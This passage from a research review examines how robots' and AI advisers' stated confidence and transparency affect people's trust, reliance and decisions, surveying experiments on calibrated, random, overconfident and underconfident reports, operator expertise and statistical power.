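Solving these equations gives *a* = 78% and *b* = 57% for the verdict-only group, and *a* = 96% and *b* = 28% for the group that also received stated confidence. These figures are rough because people who died and started again may have received a different mix of right and wrong advice. But they suggest that stated confidence reduced both disuse and misuse, as a good competence report should.

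The unequal time penalties probably made the confidence reports more useful. Suppose that dying loses the participant ten minutes of repeated searching and using the gear takes one minute. Entering a building without gear then saves time on average only if the chance of danger is below 10%. If the robot reports 95% confidence that a building is safe, the participant can skip the gear and save a minute, while a report of 78% is a good reason to put it on. The participants also could not inspect the building themselves before deciding, whereas the students choosing vehicles could check every recommendation.

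With the robot that was always right, neither kind of information made a significant difference. People who heard its confidence followed 87.8% of its advice, compared with 93.4% in the verdict-only group. The difference could easily be chance, but it could also be disuse, because a robot that never makes a mistake understates its ability whenever it gives a confidence below 100%.

The trust ratings are harder to interpret. Without extra information, people trusted the perfect robot much more than the faulty one (6.39 and 4.31). When the robots stated their confidence, the ratings were almost equal (6.18 and 6.15). Wang and colleagues suggest that people trusted the faulty robot more because the information had made it more useful, and the improvement in people's decisions supports this. But the result also shows that average trust can be nearly the same for a good robot and a faulty one,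 even when people are relying on the faulty one more sensibly.

A confidence value can help in this way only if it tends to be lower when the advice is wrong. *How Confidence Information Influences Trust and Reliance in Human-Robot Teams* (Wolff, 2022), a master's thesis at Arizona State University, reports an experiment in which 66 volunteers directed a robot through a simulated building after a disaster and decided what medical help each victim should get. The robot's recommendations were right 70% of the time, and its stated confidence also averaged 70%. But the researchers randomised the confidence value for each victim, so participants could not use it to identify the bad recommendations.

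Participants followed between 70% and 72% of the recommendations with or without the confidence display, so it made little difference to reliance. Wolff takes this as a sign of well-calibrated reliance, because the robot was also right 70% of the time. But as in the earlier delegation example, people can accept the right proportion of recommendations and still choose the wrong ones. Someone who followed 14 of 20 recommendations at random would match the robot's 70%, but about four of the 14 would be wrong.

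The thesis abstract also states that trust was higher with confidence information. Average trust was slightly higher (5.34 compared with 5.20 in the first mission, and 5.14 compared with 5.09 in the second), but the difference was not significant (p = 0.121). In an unplanned comparison, people who saw confidence as a graphic trusted the robot more than those who read it as text. Wolff treats this result (p = 0.025) as significant but another (p = 0.027) as not significant. The usual correction for three comparisons requires a p-value below 0.017, so neither result is significant after correction.

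### Confidence or explanation

A designer could also show why a robot reached its conclusion instead of how sure it is. Wang and colleagues compared the two and found no significant difference. With the faulty robot, people who saw its confidence made 91.9% of their decisions correctly, and people who saw its sensor readings made 87.0% correctly. These groups had only 19 and 18 members, so the experiment could have missed a fairly large difference in either direction.

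Participants can use the percentage to decide whether to put on protective gear, but they need the sensor readings to learn that the camera is broken and needs repair. Those who heard only the percentage still tended to feel that they understood how the robot made decisions. With the faulty robot, they rated their understanding at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 3.66 in the verdict-only group. Wang and colleagues find this worrying because the percentage doesn't show how the robot works.

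Explanation was clearly better for the students choosing vehicles. Each completed 100 missions with a basic display and 100 with a more detailed one, which Tatasciore and colleagues call high transparency. The detailed display showed the Recommender's calculations as bar graphs and marked each condition the Recommender had taken into account. If the Recommender had not accounted for rain on a vehicle's route, the graph had no rain symbol.

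With the detailed display, students accepted 91% of the correct advice, up from about 86%. They also decided a second faster, reported a lower workload and trusted the Recommender more. Overall, they chose the right vehicle in about 87% of missions instead of 83%. The display probably helped because it showed what to check, whereas a student who reads "somewhat confident" still has to find what may be wrong.

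The explanation did not reduce misuse, however. Students rejected 73% of the wrong advice with the detailed display and 72% with the basic one. Nearly all the improvement came from students accepting more correct advice, and they became more inclined to agree with the Recommender in general.

Tatasciore and colleagues expected the two kinds of information to work well together, because low confidence could prompt students to study the explanation more closely, but they found no such benefit. The students may not have needed the prompt, since they had time to examine every mission. An operator busy with other work can't do that, so the combination may still be useful in the field.

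### Confidence while the robot is driving

*Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust* (Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues, 2013) studied operators who shared control with a robot whose reliability dropped at different times. It found that feedback about the robot's confidence changed how operators divided control, independently of how much they trusted the robot.

*Designing Robots for Humans*, a set of lecture slides by Yanco, one of the researchers, gives more detail. Operators had to follow a route quickly without hitting anything while doing secondary tasks, and their pay depended on how well they did. Twelve people worked without feedback and 16 with it. Those with feedback divided control better, but they switched modes more often and had a higher workload, and their trust was no different.

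The comparison has a serious weakness, because Yanco lists the two groups as separate experiments and their average ages were 37 without feedback and 22 with it. Younger people may switch modes more quickly, whatever the display shows. The finding on trust is also uncertain, because a project report on this research in the grants database Grantome states that status feedback "can improve trust". Both the report and the slides state that feedback increases workload.

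More switching can be good or bad. An operator has to switch twice to take over before a failure and then hand back control. But if the robot's confidence drops ten times during a run and only two of the drops come before real trouble, an operator who responds to every drop will switch 20 times, 16 of them unnecessarily. Yanco recommends giving feedback only when the robot is failing. Operators would then spend less effort monitoring a display, but they would have to assume that all is well when they see nothing, which makes an undetected failure more dangerous.

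Extra workload isn't always harmful. *Robot Health Indicator* (2023), a paper on a visual cue for operators who switch between levels of autonomy, recommends keeping workload within a "sweet spot". Too much work reduces performance, while too little can make operators complacent and too trusting. The extra work of monitoring a confidence display could therefore help an operator who has almost nothing to do but hinder one who is already busy.

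The experiment also showed that operators lost trust when the robot became unreliable early in a run, but questionnaires given after the run did not capture this loss. Conlon and colleagues' online driving experiment used a questionnaire after every four tasks, so it could have missed similar changes. *Robot confidence and trust alignment* (Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues, 2013) describes measures of how closely a person's trust follows the robot's performance in real time. Such measures could show whether feedback improves what Lee and See call the temporal specificity of trust.

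### Different displays for different decisions

The three kinds of confidence can differ for the same robot on the same route. Suppose a route has ten stretches and the robot has a 95% chance of getting through each one. A moment-to-moment display would show 95% throughout, and the operator would have little reason to take over anywhere. But the robot's chance of completing the whole route is 0.95^10, or about 60%. If the operator's delegation threshold is 70%, the right decision is not to send the robot. Even if the operator took over for one stretch with no risk of failure, the chance would rise only to 63%.

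*Toward Competent Robot Apprentices* (Thierauf, Law and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that uses this kind of calculation when collecting parts for assembly. The robot multiplies the success rates of the individual steps to estimate whether a plan will work. It can refuse an instruction that is certain to fail and suggest an alternative, which makes it one of the closest counterparts to the Colorado robots. In an online study, people preferred it to robots without these abilities, but that result doesn't show whether the abilities improve reliance.

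The table compares the experiments that measured people's responses to displayed confidence. For Wang and colleagues, it covers only the faulty robot.

| Experiment | What the confidence referred to | Correct reliance | Trust | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tatasciore and colleagues | One piece of advice | No change | No change | No change |
| Wang and colleagues | One piece of advice | Better | Higher | Not analysed |
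| Wolff | One piece of advice | Not measured | No significant change | Not analysed |
| Desai and colleagues | The robot's current driving | Better | Unclear | Higher |
| Boyce and colleagues | The route ahead | Not measured | Mixed | No significant change |

Judging from these experiments, displayed confidence seems to help when it separates good advice from bad and people cannot easily do so themselves. The participants in Conlon and colleagues' game were in a similar position, because they could not see craters in the unexplored part of the map. However, none of these experiments is an independent replication of the Colorado studies, because none gave people a forecast and then let them decide whether the robot should start.

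Advice also gives people more chances to learn what a confidence level means. The students choosing vehicles got feedback on 200 missions, and the people searching buildings found out whether the robot was right each time they went in. Operators who cancel a task get no such feedback, so experiments on advice may overestimate how well people would interpret a forecast.

The nearest comparison in timing is a 2023 experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, summarised by Tatasciore and colleagues, in which participants learned before each block of missions how reliable the automated advice would be. When they knew that reliability was low, they tended to reject too much correct advice, and a detailed explanation reduced this disuse. When they knew that reliability was high, they accepted more wrong advice, and the explanation did not prevent it, possibly because they no longer examined it closely.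 A favourable competence report could similarly lead an operator to stop watching the robot.

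## Experiments in which the reported confidence was wrong

A competence report can overstate a robot's chance of success, understate it or be unrelated to it. Operators can correct for a consistent error if they know about it. If a robot always adds 20 percentage points to its true chance, an operator with a delegation threshold of 58% can approve tasks with a report above 78%. Operators can't correct a random report, so they should ignore it.

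People learned to correct for consistent errors in the stated confidence when they saw the outcome of every decision over dozens of trials. When they didn't see outcomes, most believed the stated confidence. Warnings helped people notice the error but sometimes also led them to reject good advice. The robot experiments mostly tested random confidence, so much of the evidence on consistent errors comes from experiments with software that advises people about puzzles or images.

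### Random confidence

Participants in Conlon and colleagues' driving game followed random phrases about as closely as computed ones, but each saw only about four reports. Participants in Wolff's rescue experiment had more chances to discover that the confidence values were useless, because each mission had up to 20 victims and they learned after each decision whether the victim had recovered. They also knew in advance that the robot was right 70% of the time. Overall, they relied on the robot about as much with the values as without them, but they could still have accepted more high-confidence recommendations and fewer low-confidence ones.

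Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) looked at high and low confidence separately in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*. They asked 184 people to solve 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI. The advice was right for ten puzzles and came with high, medium or low confidence. Participants did not know how reliable these labels were, and the published procedure includes no feedback on their answers. Of the 15 puzzles with a high or low label, eight (53%, little better than chance) had a label that suited the advice, meaning high confidence when it was right and low when it was wrong. In the other seven, the labels were reversed.

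Participants followed the labels anyway. The percentages below are converted from the odds that Fregosi and colleagues report.

| Effect of the advice | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice spoiled an answer that had been right | 32% | 12% |
| Right advice failed to correct an answer that had been wrong | 35% | 86% |

Accuracy rose by 20 points on puzzles with suitable labels and by only 2 points on the others. The same adviser produced both kinds of label, so the 18-point difference does not show how much more a well-calibrated adviser would improve accuracy. Each puzzle also had the same label for every participant, so some of the difference may come from the puzzles themselves.

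Fregosi and colleagues suggest that participants sensed when the confidence labels were unsuitable, since they rated advice with those labels as slightly less useful. A simpler explanation is that participants believed the labels and saw little use in correct advice labeled low-confidence.

### Overconfident reports

The erratic robot in Conlon and colleagues' game probably gave overconfident reports by accident, because the simulations apparently left out its random moves. Even one crash after a "very good" report is strong evidence that the report was wrong, since a robot correctly rated "very good" fails at most about 9% of the time. Comparing participants' first and last tasks with this robot could show whether they learned from such failures, but the symposium paper does not make this comparison.

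*Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of consistently overstated or understated confidence in two online experiments with 126 people each. Participants had to say whether photos showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. They gave an answer, saw an AI's suggestion with its confidence as a percentage, and could then change their answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average confidence was 80%, 70% or 60%, depending on the group.

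Participants practised on ten photos, rated the AI's calibration and then classified another 30 photos without feedback. In the first experiment, they got no feedback during practice either. In the second, the researchers told them beforehand whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. These participants also learned after each practice photo whether their answer was right, and learned at the end of practice how accurate the AI had been.

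| Average confidence | Warning and feedback | Noticed the error | Advice adopted | Misuse rate | Disuse rate | Accuracy gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | No | 26% | 70% | 41% | 73% | 7.2 |
| 70% | No | – | 57% | 28% | 73% | 11.9 |
| 60% | No | 29% | 40% | 30% | 83% | 6.5 |
| 80% | Yes | 74% | 46% | 32% | 80% | 8.0 |
| 70% | Yes | – | 59% | 29% | 73% | 12.5 |
| 60% | Yes | 76% | 45% | 32% | 80% | 7.0 |

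The disuse rate is high in every group, so the differences between groups are more informative than the absolute levels. Without a warning, overconfidence increased misuse by 13 points and reduced the accuracy gain by almost 5 points. Most participants thought the overconfident AI was well calibrated.

According to Fregosi and colleagues, a 2022 study by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou found that people sometimes decided more accurately when an AI appeared more confident than it was. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes a related method that also improved people's decisions. It adjusts accurate confidence values using prospect theory, which describes how people misjudge risks and probabilities.

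Exaggerated confidence can help people who underuse good advice, but the participants classifying photos did not need more encouragement to use it. They averaged 65% without the AI, so adopting all of its advice would have gained them only about 5 points. Those with the well-calibrated AI gained 12 points, which means they combined its advice with their own knowledge. The AI's overconfidence led people to adopt more of its advice, but they became less accurate.

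A robot that exaggerates its confidence would also have to adjust the exaggeration to each operator. Suppose the right threshold for approving a task is a 58% chance of success, but an overcautious operator approves only tasks reported above 80%. Adding 22 points to every report would correct this operator's decisions. But a colleague who already used the right threshold would start approving tasks with as little as a 36% chance of success.

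### Underconfident reports

Understated confidence was about as harmful in Li and colleagues' first experiment. It increased the disuse rate by 10 points and reduced the accuracy gain by 5 points. One reason may be that the AI's stated confidence of 60% was below the participants' own accuracy of 65%, while its true accuracy was above 65%. A participant who compared the two stated figures would have preferred their own answer. An error of the same size can be harmless in other cases. If a robot reports 85% instead of 95%, for example, the reported figure is still well above a threshold of 58%.

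Low expectations can also last longer than high ones. In *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use*, Barg-Walkow and Rogers told different groups of participants that an automated system was 90%, 75% or 60% reliable. Its actual reliability was 75%. Participants used it alongside a second task for two days in one experiment and four days in another. After the first day, those told 90% judged its reliability about correctly, but those told 60% still rated it too low at the end of both experiments. However, the groups differed little in how they used the automation.

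*An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues, 2021) found almost the opposite pattern with automated cars. In the experiment, 42 students watched videos of a car approaching hazards and said whether they would take over. The car did not state its confidence. The first ten videos created a false impression by showing a car that either always coped or always failed. In the next 20, it failed one, four or six times.

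The students' trust ratings quickly came to match the car's real performance, whichever videos they had seen first. But students who had seen failures first still made fewer takeover decisions that matched what the car then did, and they were less likely to change their minds after seeing the outcome. A misleading introduction could therefore still affect people's decisions even when a questionnaire suggests they have got over it.

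Underconfident reports can be harder to detect than overconfident ones, which are exposed when the robot fails. If an underconfident report leads the operator to cancel a task, the operator doesn't see whether the robot would have succeeded. The operator may still notice that approved tasks go better than predicted, but this is hard to detect when the report is a phrase such as "good" rather than a percentage.

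### Learning from outcomes

The participants with puzzles and photos kept following inaccurate confidence, but they saw few or no outcomes. There is good evidence that people can learn to discount it when they see more. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) gave 200 people 50 trials each, with immediate feedback and no warning. Participants watched moving dots for one second, saw an AI's answer about which colour had more dots and its confidence in that answer, and judged whether the answer was right. The two colours had equal numbers of dots, so people could improve only by learning what the confidence meant.

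The AI was right half the time in all four groups. The typical confidence values below are the medians of the distributions the researchers used.

| Stated confidence | Typical value when right | Typical value when wrong | Correct judgements, trials 1–10 | Correct judgements, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
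| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

People with the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers in the first ten trials but only 19% in the last ten. The standard group ended at 18%, so the extra misuse had almost disappeared.

Li and Steyvers explain the improvement with a model in which people turn the stated confidence, *c*, into their own estimate of the chance that the AI is right, *v*:

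log(*v* / (1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × log(*c* / (1 − *c*))

Here *b* is general trust in the AI and *w* is how strongly the person responds to its confidence. After each trial, both change in proportion to the gap between what the person expected and what happened. When the AI reports 50%, the last term is zero, so only *b* matters. At first, people took a report of 50% to mean the AI had about a 65% chance of being right. By the end, based on the estimated values of *b*, this had fallen to 13% for the overconfident AI and risen to 92% for the underconfident one.

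With the underconfident AI, people updated their general trust much more when it was right than when it was wrong (learning rates of 0.51 and 0.14). Successes after low confidence reports were therefore especially useful for correcting the error, but operators don't see these successes when they cancel.

Reversed confidence was much harder to learn. In the group given reversed reports, 44% of people failed to exceed 60% accuracy over the last 20 trials, compared with less than 15% in the other groups. Their estimated response to confidence had fallen to about zero, so on average they had stopped following the reports but had not learned to do the opposite. This suggests that people might also learn to ignore random reports, although the experiment did not test any.

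The conditions favoured learning, because the values for right and wrong answers barely overlapped and someone who knew the pattern could have judged 97% of trials correctly. A gap of ten points, as in the photo experiments, is much harder to detect from outcomes. The AI was right about seven of the ten practice photos, but an AI that was 80% accurate would do no better than that about a third of the time. A standard test would need about 110 outcomes to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The participants who recognised the error in Li and colleagues' second experiment must therefore have relied mostly on the warning.

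Robot operators would also learn more slowly. The 50 trials took about nine minutes, but a field team that sends out a robot three times a day would need more than two weeks to see as many outcomes. Conditions at the site might change before then, and the error in the reports might change with them.

A dramatic failure can change behaviour faster, but the effect may not last. *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025) exposed people in a driving simulator to an automation failure. Participants' trust fell immediately but later recovered fully. Recovery is reasonable after an isolated fault, but if the fault recurs on every foggy day, the driver needs to remember that it is linked to fog.

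### Warnings

A warning can replace some of this experience, but people may apply it too broadly. In an experiment by Li and colleagues, participants who were told that the AI was overconfident adopted 46% of its advice, less than participants with the well-calibrated AI. Misuse fell, but disuse rose, and accuracy did not improve significantly.

The warning's wording may have contributed to this overcorrection. It gave the example of an AI that claims 90% confidence but is right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points, when the actual gap was 10. Someone who subtracted 20 points from the average report of 80% would estimate the AI's accuracy at 60%, below the average person's own, and reject advice that was worth considering.

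This cannot explain the results for the underconfident AI. The warning meant that the AI's advice was better than it appeared, but people did not adopt significantly more of it, and their trust in its predictions fell from 4.99 to 4.42. They seem to have taken any fault in the AI's confidence as a sign that its answers were worse too.

General warnings may also have too little effect. UC Merced's *Study: People Facing Life-or-Death Choice Put Too Much Trust in AI* (2024) describes an experiment in which a robot gave random advice in simulated life-or-death decisions. The researchers warned participants that the robot had limited abilities and could be wrong, but about two-thirds still changed their minds when it disagreed with them.

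Operators seem to rely on a robot more appropriately when they have more specific information about its reliability. In *The Effect of Reliability Information and Risk on Appropriate Reliance* (Talone, 2019), people guarded the edge of a search area in virtual reality while a robot looked for objects inside it. The robot was 90% reliable in some surroundings and 10% reliable in others. Compared with people who had minimal information, those who knew which factors affected the robot's reliability relied on it more when it performed well and less when it performed badly.

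Specific information about errors does not always reduce trust either. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* describes an experiment with target-recognition software. People who knew about the software's response bias, its tendency towards one kind of error such as false alarms, trusted it more than those who did not (p = 0.040).

This suggests adding a warning to competence reports, such as "this robot's confidence is usually about 20 points too high on wet ground". An operator could then correct the reports made on wet ground and leave the others unchanged. But the designers would have to know about the error, and the most dangerous errors are probably the ones nobody has discovered.

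### Accurate reports in the experiments that found a benefit

The positive results in the online driving game came from simulations that modelled the task almost perfectly for the good driver. In Wang and colleagues' building search, the faulty robot's reports were useful only because its other sensors could contradict the camera. If all the sensors had missed the same gunman, the robot could have been confidently wrong, and participants would have had less reason to put on protective gear.

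How much such errors matter depends on the stakes. The 53% break-even accuracy in the earlier delegation example assumed errors were equally common in both directions. Suppose instead that the robot recognises all easy tasks but mistakes some hard ones for easy because its model leaves out mud. If a failure loses 2 points, following the reports is never worse than having none, because an operator without reports should approve every task anyway.

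If a failure loses 5 points, the best policy without reports is to cancel everything, which averages −0.25 points per task. Accurate reports raise the average to +0.075. But if the robot mistakes more than 22% of the hard tasks for easy ones, an operator who follows its reports does worse than one who cancels everything. Mistaking easy tasks for hard ones does less harm here. Even if the robot did this every time, the operator would only cancel everything and be no worse off than without reports.

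Reports that help people in a game where the robot's model is accurate may not help on terrain that the model describes badly. Researchers could test this by adding a hazard to some tasks and omitting it from the robot's simulations. They could also show half the participants how cancelled tasks would have ended, to find out whether seeing those outcomes helps people recognise which reports to distrust.

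## What the measures, samples and tasks allow one to conclude

The experiments on competence reports measured trust with questionnaires, recorded who controlled the robot, and tracked mission outcomes. None of these measures alone shows whether operators rely on the robot for the right tasks. Counting separately how often operators correctly delegated and how often they correctly declined to would show this much better. Even with better measures, the results would depend on who took part and what they had to do.

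### Trust, control and outcomes

Conlon and colleagues measured trust in their online driving game with the Multidimensional Measure of Trust, a questionnaire whose ratings don't by themselves show whether trust is calibrated. A rating of 5 out of 7 can't be compared with a success rate of 70%, because nobody has established what rating a robot that succeeds 70% of the time should get.

Conlon and colleagues suggest developing scales for a robot's reasoning, because participants may have rated only the robot's driving. A simpler first step would be to ask participants about the driving and the reports separately.

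Questionnaires also miss when trust changes. In *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task* (Dekarske, Bales and colleagues, 2024), 65 people directed a simulated robot arm on a space station and could adjust a trust slider at any time. In some trials the arm placed every item correctly, and in others it misplaced half of them. A slider can link a change in trust to a particular event, but the timing of people's adjustments depended mainly on how far the arm had got with its task, and less on whether it placed items correctly.

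Control proportion measures reliance more directly, but it does not account for which moves the robot made. An operator who steers only on safe stretches can have the same score as one who steers only past the craters. Conlon and colleagues acknowledge that the measure assumes the robot's ability stays constant.

Outcomes depend on the operator's driving as well as their judgement. Someone who steers carefully all the way may never lose the robot, even if they don't know when to rely on it.

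### Correct delegation and correct refusal

A better measure must include both the share of suitable tasks that the operator gives to the robot (correct delegation) and the share of unsuitable tasks that the operator withholds (correct refusal). A task is suitable if the robot's chance of success is above the delegation threshold, even if the robot then fails.

The example below uses the earlier payoffs. Half the tasks have a 90% chance of success and half have a 30% chance. It shows three ways a report might change an operator's decisions.

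| Effect of the report | Correct delegation | Correct refusal | Tasks approved | Points per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No report | 70% | 40% | 65% | −0.17 |
| More caution | 50% | 60% | 45% | −0.18 |
| More confidence | 90% | 20% | 85% | −0.16 |
| Better choices | 90% | 60% | 65% | +0.01 |

Only the last report improves both rates, yet it is also the only one that leaves the share of approved tasks unchanged.

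The two rates can also respond to different causes. *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust* summarises Hussein and colleagues' experiment with a simulated swarm of drones. Trust that came from the swarm's reliability led people to rely on it more, while trust that came from its transparency led them to make more correct rejections.

To calculate the rates, researchers need to know the robot's chance of success on every task, including those the operator refused. This is hard to estimate with a physical robot, because even 20 runs at a success rate of 70% would leave a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. Field researchers would therefore have to choose tasks where the chance of success is clearly above or below the threshold. If the operator can drive the robot manually, researchers also need to separate refusals that led to manual driving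 from those that ended the task.

Norton and colleagues propose dozens of metrics for robots that assess themselves. Trust is only one of five in their human-factors category. They also suggest counting cases of overuse and disuse after a mission. Two of their metrics for the robot's decisions would also work for operators. "Risk-averse reward" assigns separate values to a right decision, a wrong one and a refusal, much like the points in the delivery experiment. An "accuracy vs. rejection curve" plots the success rate on accepted tasks against the share of tasks refused.

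In the example, the robot succeeds at 60% of all tasks. If an operator refuses half of them at random, the success rate on the rest is still 60%. The rate rises to 78% with a report that is right 80% of the time, and to 90% with a perfect report. A more cautious operator accepts fewer tasks, but only better selection raises the success rate for a given number of accepted tasks.

Another metric, "expectations", tests calibration most directly. Researchers ask the operator what will happen and compare the answer with the result. Norton and colleagues distinguish this from "projection clarity", which measures how easily the operator can make a prediction, right or wrong. A random report could improve projection clarity while making expectations less accurate. Measuring both would help explain why participants in the driving game followed random phrases.

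Simple counts of interventions are harder to interpret. Norton and colleagues treat interventions as a possible sign that the robot's behaviour doesn't match the operator's intentions. But a competence report is supposed to prompt some interventions, so an increase may mean that the report is working. Norton and colleagues also caution that some of their metrics still lack thorough validation.

### What 21 people can show

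The physical trials were small, unlike the two online experiments, which had 255 and 155 participants. Conlon was the only supervisor in the laboratory demonstration, and *Evaluating a Competency-Aware Robot for an Autonomous Exploration Mission* describes a study of 21 people.

A study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 2.8 standard errors. The figure is the sum of 1.96, the usual cut-off for significance, and 0.84, which provides the 80% chance. For 21 people, measured in standard deviations, this gives:

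- Everyone sees both conditions: 2.8 / √21 ≈ 0.61
- Groups of 10 and 11: 2.8 × √(1/10 + 1/11) ≈ 1.22

These figures are slightly too low because researchers have to estimate the standard deviation from the same few participants. The corrected values are about 0.64 and 1.3.

An effect of 1.3 standard deviations is very large, because it would mean that the average person with reports did better than about 90% of the people without them. Groups of 10 and 11 would have only about a 70% chance of detecting even a difference of 1.13 standard deviations, which was the difference in capability trust between good and erratic drivers in the online game.

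The design in which everyone sees both conditions is better, but its detectable effect of 0.64 is measured in standard deviations of the difference between each person's two scores. If the two scores correlate at 0.8, the study can detect an effect of about 0.4 standard deviations of the scores, but if they correlate at only 0.2, the effect must be about 0.8 to be detected. Researchers can raise the correlation by giving each person more runs in both conditions, because averages over more runs vary less by chance.

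To detect a small effect of 0.2 standard deviations, a study would need about 200 people if everyone saw both conditions, or nearly 800 if they were split into two groups. Testing 200 people is easy online, but it would take ten working weeks with a physical robot and four participants a day. A null result from the 21-person study would therefore be weak evidence against small or moderate benefits. A significant result would probably exaggerate the effect, because only large estimates reach significance in a small study.

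### Who supervises the robot

The brief training in the driving game was enough for a robot with four direction buttons, but supervising a real robot takes more skill. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) tested whether experience matters by asking 27 people to supervise a simulated tracked robot as it explored four tunnels. They classed 11 participants as novices, 11 as intermediate and 5 as experienced. Participants could intervene once in each tunnel by setting a waypoint. The researchers then continued the simulation and compared how much ground the robot covered with how much it covered when left alone.

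Novices intervened earlier, often as soon as the robot stopped or came close to a wall. Experienced operators gave it more time to recover and were better at directing it away from the problem. The robot covered significantly more ground after interventions by experienced and intermediate operators than it did alone, but not after interventions by novices. Yet novices were about as confident as experienced operators (7.0 and 6.8 out of 10), while intermediates rated their confidence at 4.2.

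The evidence for these differences is weaker than it looks from the printed statistics. The tests treat the 108 interventions as independent, although each person made four. With an overall p-value of 0.036 for ground covered, no comparison of two groups within that test could have a p-value below about 0.004, yet the paper prints values below 0.001 for several. Judging by the degrees of freedom, the robot also appears to have made only one run per tunnel on its own. With so few runs, the lack of a significant difference between novices and the robot (p = 0.13) doesn't show that novices were no help.

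Still, the pattern matters for competence reports, because the right response to a low report depends on how well the operator can drive. Suppose the robot has a 50% chance of success, the payoffs are those used earlier, and the effort of taking over subtracts 0.3 points. An operator with an 80% chance of success should take over, since this earns 0.1 points on average, compared with −0.25 for cancelling. An operator with a 50% chance should cancel, because taking over would earn −0.8. The same accurate report could lead both to the right decision, but only if they judged their own ability correctly, and the novices' confidence suggests that some would misjudge it.

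Novices might also gain more from reports. In one tunnel the robot did well until late in the run, and it covered more ground alone than after human intervention. An accurate report of high competence might have persuaded people not to intervene. Most participants also said they would prefer the robot to ask for help than to have to notice problems themselves. Results from online workers could therefore overstate or understate the benefit to trained operators.

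In *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022) studied highly trained operators in the field. They analysed four one-hour missions in caves and ran 12 half-hour missions on an outdoor course. Two operators, each with about 100 runs of experience, supervised teams of three or four physical robots searching for hidden objects. In half of the 12 outdoor missions, the operators could direct the robots, and in the other half they could only confirm what the robots had found.

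The teams found 90 of 96 objects with operator control and 81 without it, but the operators reported significantly higher mental demand when they had control. On routine courses, the results were similar with and without control. The operators helped most when the robots got into difficulty. In one mission without operator control, for example, a narrow gap kept the robots out of part of the course. One such obstacle could account for several objects in the nine-object difference, and with two operators and six pairs of missions, it is hard to say how far the result would generalise.

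The missions also show how much the online game simplified the operator's choice. Expert operators spent about 70% of the time in "directed autonomy", assigning tasks or marking priority areas while the robots drove. They seldom steered by hand. Control proportion would count most of that time as robot control and leave out the operators' main contribution. A low report might give such an operator a reason to send a different robot or change the search order.

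The benefit of competence reports may also differ among people with the same training. *The benefits of automation transparency* (2025) found that making automation more transparent helped people use it more accurately only if they had better control of their attention. If competence reports worked the same way, the average benefit among online workers could not predict the benefit to a team selected for its ability to concentrate.

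### Stakes, session length and simulation

An operator who may lose a vehicle, rather than part of a small bonus, might read reports more carefully, or ignore a favourable one and drive by hand. Physical trials don't necessarily show how operators would respond to that risk. Robinson and colleagues had safety observers follow each robot and stop it before it damaged itself, so the operators rarely had to worry about losing one. Researchers can at least vary the stakes within an experiment, as Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) did for automated advice in *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*.

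Short tasks favour reports made in advance, because little can change before the task ends. If conditions on a site change at random, once every 30 minutes on average, the initial report has a 94% chance of still applying after two minutes and a 37% chance after half an hour. A result from a game that lasts a few minutes is therefore weak evidence about the value of a single report at the start of a half-hour mission.

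The biggest difference from field use is probably that the simulations behind the reports matched the driving game almost exactly, so the reports were nearly as accurate as they could be for the robot that followed its plan. The benefit that Conlon and colleagues found is best understood as the benefit of very good reports. In the earlier delegation example, a report that is right only 70% of the time loses almost two-thirds of the benefit of a perfect one.

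The game also included an erratic robot and random reports, but neither reproduces the errors of a field robot, whose model may be right about most hazards and consistently wrong about one.

### Reviews of transparency experiments

Experiments on automation transparency, a broader category than competence reports, have similar limits. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews 17 experiments, selected from 1,575 screened papers. They tested displays that showed what an automated system was doing, why, or what it would do next. Twelve of the experiments used people without expertise in the field, only four used experts, and the samples ranged from 10 to 176 participants.

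The benefits of transparency depended on the task. When people had to accept or reject a system's proposals, transparency improved both correct acceptance and correct rejection in three experiments, and no experiment found that it made decisions less accurate. Supervisors who could intervene also tended to do better with transparency. There was no clear pattern for people who only monitored the system. The benefits for decision-making are encouraging for competence reports, which are also meant to inform decisions.

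Experts did not always benefit, however. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019) describes tests in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant. Van de Merwe and colleagues report that there were three experiments, all with licensed operators. In the first two, information about individual components helped operators respond faster, detect more problems and complete more of their goals, with less perceived workload. In the third, an automated agent ran the whole plant and separate displays showed its activities. The displays brought no clear benefit, and operators detected fewer deviations in the process. All three experiments used qualified operators and a realistic simulator, yet the results changed with the kind of automation and where the information appeared.

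More recent studies have also tested trained operators. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 nautical navigators to interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. Van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports that transparency affected situation awareness and task performance in collision avoidance, but not workload. So findings from students and online workers may well extend to professionals in some settings.

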